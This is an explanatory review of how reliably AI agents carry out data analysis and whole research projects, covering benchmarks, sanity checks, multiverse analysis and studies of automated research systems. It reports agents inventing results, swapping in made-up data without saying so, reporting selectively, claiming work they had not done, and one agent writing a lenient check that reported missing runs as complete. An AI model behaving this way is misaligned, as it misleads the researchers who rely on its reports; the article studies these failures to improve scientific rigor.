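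| Model | No-go right, before | No-go right, after | Go right, before | Go right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

GPT-6 Astra improved most, but it also made more mistakes when it should have continued. The other 12 models all stayed below 50% on no-go decisions, so pressure to finish can't be the whole explanation.

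Stating the rules for each check, without mentioning completion, had almost the opposite effect in a smaller experiment with two of the models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on no-go decisions rose by 25 points to 44%, and its accuracy on go decisions barely changed. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on go decisions fell by 42 points, and its 12-point gain on no-go decisions could have been chance.

Agents did much better on 16 extra genetics tasks. Three OpenAI models got 62 of 72 no-go decisions right when their instructions set out the checks and the consequences of failing them. In first attempts, correct no-go decisions fell from 20 of 24 to 17 when the instructions left out the consequences. All of the drop came from studies that compare the genes of people with and without a disease. These studies require agents to check whether the two groups differ in ancestry, which can make a harmless gene look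 like a cause. Agents made the right decision at that check in 4 of 6 cases when the instructions stated the consequences, and in none when they didn't.

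## From a correct number to a supported conclusion

An analysis can follow the rules of statistics and still be a weak basis for a claim, because another analysis that follows the same rules might give a different result. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, show how easily this happens. They gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and told the other to find no link. Both agents had to use methods an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose which people to include, how to weight them and which other variables to adjust for. Each agent got the result it was after:

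| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second interval is more than twice as wide as the first and includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis can't rule out the link the first found. The link is also tiny. The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27 points, and 50 nmol/L more vitamin D would go with a score less than a quarter of a point lower. Someone who read only one report would conclude either "significant" or "no evidence", and neither describes the data well.

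### Selective reporting

Selective reporting means running several analyses and reporting only the ones that came out well. Suppose there is no real effect and an agent runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one is significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower. But a reader who sees one p-value can't tell how many others the agent calculated first.

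Analysts can also disagree without anyone hiding anything. In a study of the football question that BLADE uses, 20 of the 29 teams given the same data found significant evidence that dark-skinned players get more red cards, and nine didn't. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with agents, using four language models and three datasets, including the football data. A separate agent, running on one of the same four models, audited the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them, for example because an agent had invented its results. The results of the remaining runs still differed, and on one dataset they differed even in the direction of the effect.

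Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to encouraging the agent to hunt for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions, but the bias remained among the runs it approved.

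Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect in that study. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposite prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. They tried different analyses, then tended to choose a final one that fitted their belief. The two studies used different prompts and questions, which may explain the difference. Either way, readers would want to see the prompt, which Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing with the code and data.

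### Disturbing the data

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, propose a way to test whether an agent's "yes" comes from the data at all. The agent answers a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and the test has three steps:

1. A program makes small changes that shouldn't affect a good analyst. It adds irrelevant columns, replaces the column names with generic ones, swaps the names around, or puts a statement before the question that the answer is surely yes (or surely no). The agent runs 20 times with each of these five changes, which gives 100 answers.
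2. The program then shuffles every column separately. Each column keeps its values, but any relationship between the columns disappears. The agent gives another 100 answers, with the same five changes as before.
3. Two checks compare the answers.

The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. It resamples the 100 answers 10,000 times and passes if fewer than 5% of the resampled averages are 50 or below. The Overlap check measures how far the answers on real data resemble those on shuffled data:

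$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\, dx$$

Here each $f$ is the distribution of answers. The result is 0 if the two distributions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical, and the check passes below 0.2. As a simplified example, suppose an agent says yes in 70% of runs on the real data and in 40% of runs on the shuffled data. The overlap is 0.4 for the yes answers plus 0.3 for the no answers, or 0.7, so the agent fails the check. It says yes more often on the real data, but it also says yes on the shuffled data too often for a yes to be strong evidence.

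Rewolinski and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 of BLADE's datasets. Five passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check, so a positive conclusion was poorly supported for six of the 11. The agent's average answer was no for five of those six, so the poor support doesn't mean it was usually wrong about them. But all 11 datasets produced a yes in at least one run, so someone who runs the agent only once could get a poorly supported yes.

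On the sixth dataset, which concerns student–teacher ratios in schools, the agent's average answer was 55.8, but the overlap was 0.28, above the threshold of 0.2. A dataset on mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 0.10. The threshold is a choice, and the schools dataset would also have passed at 0.3.

When the agent found a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. In the second case, the agent reported selectively within a single run, and a user who read only the conclusion wouldn't see that.

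One of the five changes seems a little unfair, because swapping the column names could mislead a person too, even though the separate column descriptions stayed correct. The checks also can't detect confounding. Suppose the kidney-stone file had ten times as many patients in the same proportions. An agent that pooled the patients would nearly always say that treatment B works better, and would find no difference in the shuffled file, so it would pass both checks with the wrong answer.

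The full procedure takes 200 runs for each question. Five runs on the real data were enough to classify most of the datasets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. Asking the agent how sure it is, which would take less computation, didn't work. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual shares at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

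### Running many defensible analyses

Unlike the sanity checks, a multiverse analysis examines the agent's individual choices. The analyst lists them, runs every defensible combination and reports all the results. Three ways to handle outliers, four sets of control variables and two statistical models, for instance, make 24 analyses. If 23 of them agree, the choices hardly matter, but if the result depends on one choice, the analyst knows which one to investigate.

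*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a harness that applies this method to agents that analyse brain scans. Brain-imaging researchers have good reason to want it, because when seventy teams analysed one dataset, no two used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially. Brain Researcher lets a scientist fix the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success before anything runs. A final review labels each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

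One test used scans of 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without. The agent ran 480 combinations of choices to examine three hypotheses that a collaborator had specified in advance, and none of the three held in every combination. The second hypothesis was that the two groups differ more in the connections between brain systems than in the connections within them. It held in 12 of 24 distinct comparisons, which sounds like a toss-up, but the results split completely by how the analysis measured a connection:

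| Measure of connection | Comparisons that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 100% |
| Spearman correlation | 100% |
| Partial correlation | 0% |
| Mutual information | 0% |

The overall share of 50% depends on which measures the researchers included. Without mutual information, it would have been 67%. The measures also differ in what they detect. A Pearson correlation shows whether activity in two regions rises and falls together, while a partial correlation shows whether it still does once the activity they share with other regions is removed. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the share as a probability. They label the claim as qualified and say that finding out why the measures disagree will take further work.

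The first version of this result was wrong. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every significant difference as support for the hypothesis, even when the difference was in the opposite direction, so support appeared nearly universal. Brain Researcher's automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and outputs. Running hundreds of analyses did not expose the error because they all used the same faulty rule.

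Running a multiverse analysis also doesn't settle which analyses belong in it. In the kidney-stone data, the pooled comparison favours B by 4.6 points, and the two standard adjusted comparisons favour A by 5.4 and 4.8. Two of the three analyses favour A, but the reason to prefer A is what is known about how doctors chose the operation. Adding several more ways of pooling the patients would make most of the analyses favour B without changing the evidence.

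### Problems built to have one defensible answer

A benchmark can hardly mark one analysis as correct if several are defensible. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the data so that careful checking rules out all but one answer. The benchmark, from OpenAI and the genetics company Herasight, has 103 problems, mostly in genetics.

One problem concerns LDL cholesterol. A study has invited 520 people, and the agent has to find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest association with cholesterol, and how large its effect is. The answer must describe what cholesterol levels would be without treatment, among everyone invited. Three features of the data get in the way:

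- Some people take statins, which lower their measured cholesterol. A file with earlier untreated measurements for 100 people lets the agent estimate everyone's untreated level.
- People with high cholesterol were more likely to attend the clinic for the measurement. The agent has to give more weight to the kinds of people who tended to stay away.
- Two of the variants have technical faults, and each takes a different quality check to find.

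The second correction is inverse-probability weighting. Suppose a study invites 50 people with a cholesterol level of 150 and 50 with a level of 100. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second attend, the average among attendees is 140. The correction weights each attendee by one divided by their group's chance of attending, which is 1.25 for the first group and 5 for the second. Both groups then count as 50 people, and the average is 125, which is correct for everyone invited.

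In GeneBench, the stored answer is the estimate that the right method gives on the files the agent receives. Li and Ho didn't use the value they put into the simulation, because random variation in the sample could keep even a perfect analysis from recovering it. They then ran plausible wrong analyses, such as skipping the weighting, to confirm that these gave clearly different answers. They also adjusted the data so that any reasonable cutoff in a quality check leads to the same result.

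The problems have between 3 and 13 points at which a wrong choice spoils the answer, with a median of 6. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of being right at each point, it would solve 51% of problems with three points, 26% with six and 5% with 13. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 25.0% of the time and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro 33.2%. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 11.2%, but the comparison didn't include Anthropic's models. GPT-5, the oldest model in the series, scored only 3.5%, so newer models have probably beaten all these scores by now.

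Agents often noticed a problem but didn't act on it. In a task about cancer mutations, GPT-5.4 tested removing some suspicious clusters of mutations and saw the estimate change, but kept them anyway, while GPT-5.5 removed them. Agents did something similar in the quality-control tasks where they calculated a failing value and carried on.

GeneBench tests whether an agent can find the one answer that the evidence supports. Real data often support several answers, and an agent trained only on problems like GeneBench's might learn to expect just one.

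### Published findings and new data

Many benchmarks based on real data take their answers from published papers. In *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026), language models extracted ten candidate findings from each of 22 recent papers on single-cell biology and assembled code to reproduce them. People ran the code and kept a finding only if the results matched the paper, which left 41 findings from 13 papers. Most of the discarded findings may still be sound, because the models sometimes invented the output of specialised tools, and the code then couldn't confirm anything.

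The agent receives the data and an open question, such as how certain signalling molecules change in ageing muscle. GPT-4o breaks the agent's answer and the published one into individual facts, compares them and gives a score from 1 to 5. On a sample of 25 answers, GPT-4o's scores were within one point of the typical expert's at least 92% of the time. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 2.58.

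Reproducing a published figure shows that the code and data lead to it, but the finding may still be false. The judge doesn't penalise extra findings, but an agent that contradicts the paper loses marks even if the paper is wrong. The score also depends only on the final answer, so an agent that remembered the paper could score well without a sound analysis. Panigrahi and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing recent papers and removing questions that models could answer from memory.

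Testing a claim on new data is a better check. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) collects 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested that way. Before each test, the team wrote down what would count as success, typically a significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty claims met the criteria. A benchmark that treated the original papers as true would have rewarded agents for confirming the other 19 as well.

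The 19 claims may still be true. A replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss one real effect in five, and the effect may differ between populations. The 39 claims also aren't a random sample of social science, because Nguyen and colleagues kept only those with complete records.

In the main experiment, the agents received the new data and the replication code, and had to plan the test, run it and decide whether the claim met the criteria. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 claims (77%, give or take about 13 points), and GPT-5-mini on 19, no better than a coin toss. GPT-5 agreed less often when it had the data but no code. Finding new data was harder still. In a separate test on 19 of the studies, GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 12 studies, but all of them for only three. The grader accepted only the sources on its list, so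 some of GPT-5's other suggestions may have been usable.

### Whole research papers

Some agents carry out a whole research project, from idea to finished paper, and readers see only what the agent includes in the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task, so that the answers could not be in either system's training data, and designed a test to catch each kind of misconduct.

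Researchers tested for leakage by secretly reversing 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored between 97% and 100%. These scores were high because the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, not because it had seen the test labels. The finished papers didn't always mention this, so a reader could see a perfect or near-perfect score without knowing that the system hadn't properly used the benchmark.

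To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally good measures of accuracy and arranged the test data so that results looked better on one of them. Neither system systematically reported the measure with the better results. The order of the measures in the prompt influenced which one Agent Laboratory reported, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both and reported a measure of its own.

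The test for selective reporting gave the clearest result. Each system ranks its finished experiments and develops or reports the best. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, reversed the order of their test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. Test scores shouldn't influence the choice, so the choices should have stayed the same:

| Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
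|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The full paper reports that two such systems let test scores influence which experiments they favoured, though neither trained on the test data. Kasirzadeh's shorter account, mentioned earlier, described this less precisely as using test data during training. The effect on a published score is similar to that of training on test data, because the best of many test results is partly luck.

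These faults are hard to find from the paper alone. A language model that read only the papers detected them with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. This is a good reason to publish logs, but the model also raised false alarms on 30% of the projects without faults. If 10 papers in 100 had a fault, it would flag about 35, and only 8 of those would be faulty.

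Both systems used models that are now old. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and set out what a good one would have to contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit, and produced 135 papers in total. None met all the requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check.

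The most common defects were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the agent's own records (85) and claims of work that the agent hadn't done (68). Many papers had more than one. Some of the mismatches could be carelessness rather than the fraud that "integrity" may suggest, and only two papers contained results that the agent had typed in and presented as computed. A false claim of completed work is serious whatever the cause, because readers can't detect it.

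The check was also strict, since a paper failed if it broke any one of the rules. If a paper could pass by satisfying 90% of them, 104 of the 135 would still fail. The results differed sharply between agents:

| Agent | Passed every integrity rule (of 15) | Passed at least 90% of the rules (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 |

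GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers as well as everyone else's. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same papers, reports that the judge had to justify each verdict and point to evidence. This makes favouritism easier to detect but doesn't rule it out. A second judge from another company would be a useful check on the first-place result. Self-preference is less likely to explain why six agents failed completely, since the judge passed some papers by Claude Opus 5.5.

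The agents had up to five chances to review and improve their work, but Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods under two settings but scheduled them under only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the four missing runs were never done.

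### Asking agents to refute their own claims

Fa and Culjak argue that agents should spend less effort supporting a claim and more trying to refute it. Their reason is that tests eliminate broken versions when an agent rewrites a program, but nothing comparable eliminates wrong explanations when it reanalyses a dataset. Each round of rewriting leaves fewer candidates, while each round of reanalysis can add another plausible explanation. In the past, few scientists had time to look hard for reasons they might be wrong. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, so researchers have less excuse for leaving those attempts out of a paper.

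They point to an existing system, POPPER, which designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail. It combines the results using e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

An agent can multiply the e-values of successive tests and claim a finding only if the product reaches 20. This keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however many tests it runs. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01, which convert to e-values of 5, 0.625 and 5. Their product is 15.6, which is below 20, but an agent that left out the middle test could report 25. The 5% limit holds only if the product includes every test and each test is valid given what the agent has already seen in the data.

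Checking an agent's conclusions has practical problems. An agent's checks can repeat its original mistake, as Claude Fable 5's did with the schedule. Panigrahi and colleagues added a critic, a second step in which a model reviews the finished analysis and can ask for changes. It raised one model's average score from 2.08 to 2.40 and lowered another's from 1.85 to 1.73. Criticising the plan before the analysis began made both models do worse. Running many checks can also cast doubt on a true claim. If a true claim faces 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will fail at least one 64% of the time.

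The computing cost is modest for a claim that matters. Li and Ho estimate that one attempt at a GeneBench problem costs less than a dollar, while an expert would need 10 to 40 hours. At that price, the 200 sanity-check runs would cost less than 200 dollars, though longer analyses would cost more. The papers in *Into the Unknown* took an average of about 14 hours each to write and about 28 minutes to grade. People's time is harder to save because somebody has to decide which analyses are defensible, read the ones that disagree and sometimes read the code, as with Brain Researcher's sign error.

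Some doubts can't be settled with the existing data. POPPER's tests are all analyses of stored data, and Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments as well. The kidney-stone file, for example, doesn't record the surgeon, so an agent can't learn from it whether the better surgeons did more of one operation. Settling that doubt would take new records or a trial that randomly assigned patients to treatments, and a trial costs far more than rerunning an agent.
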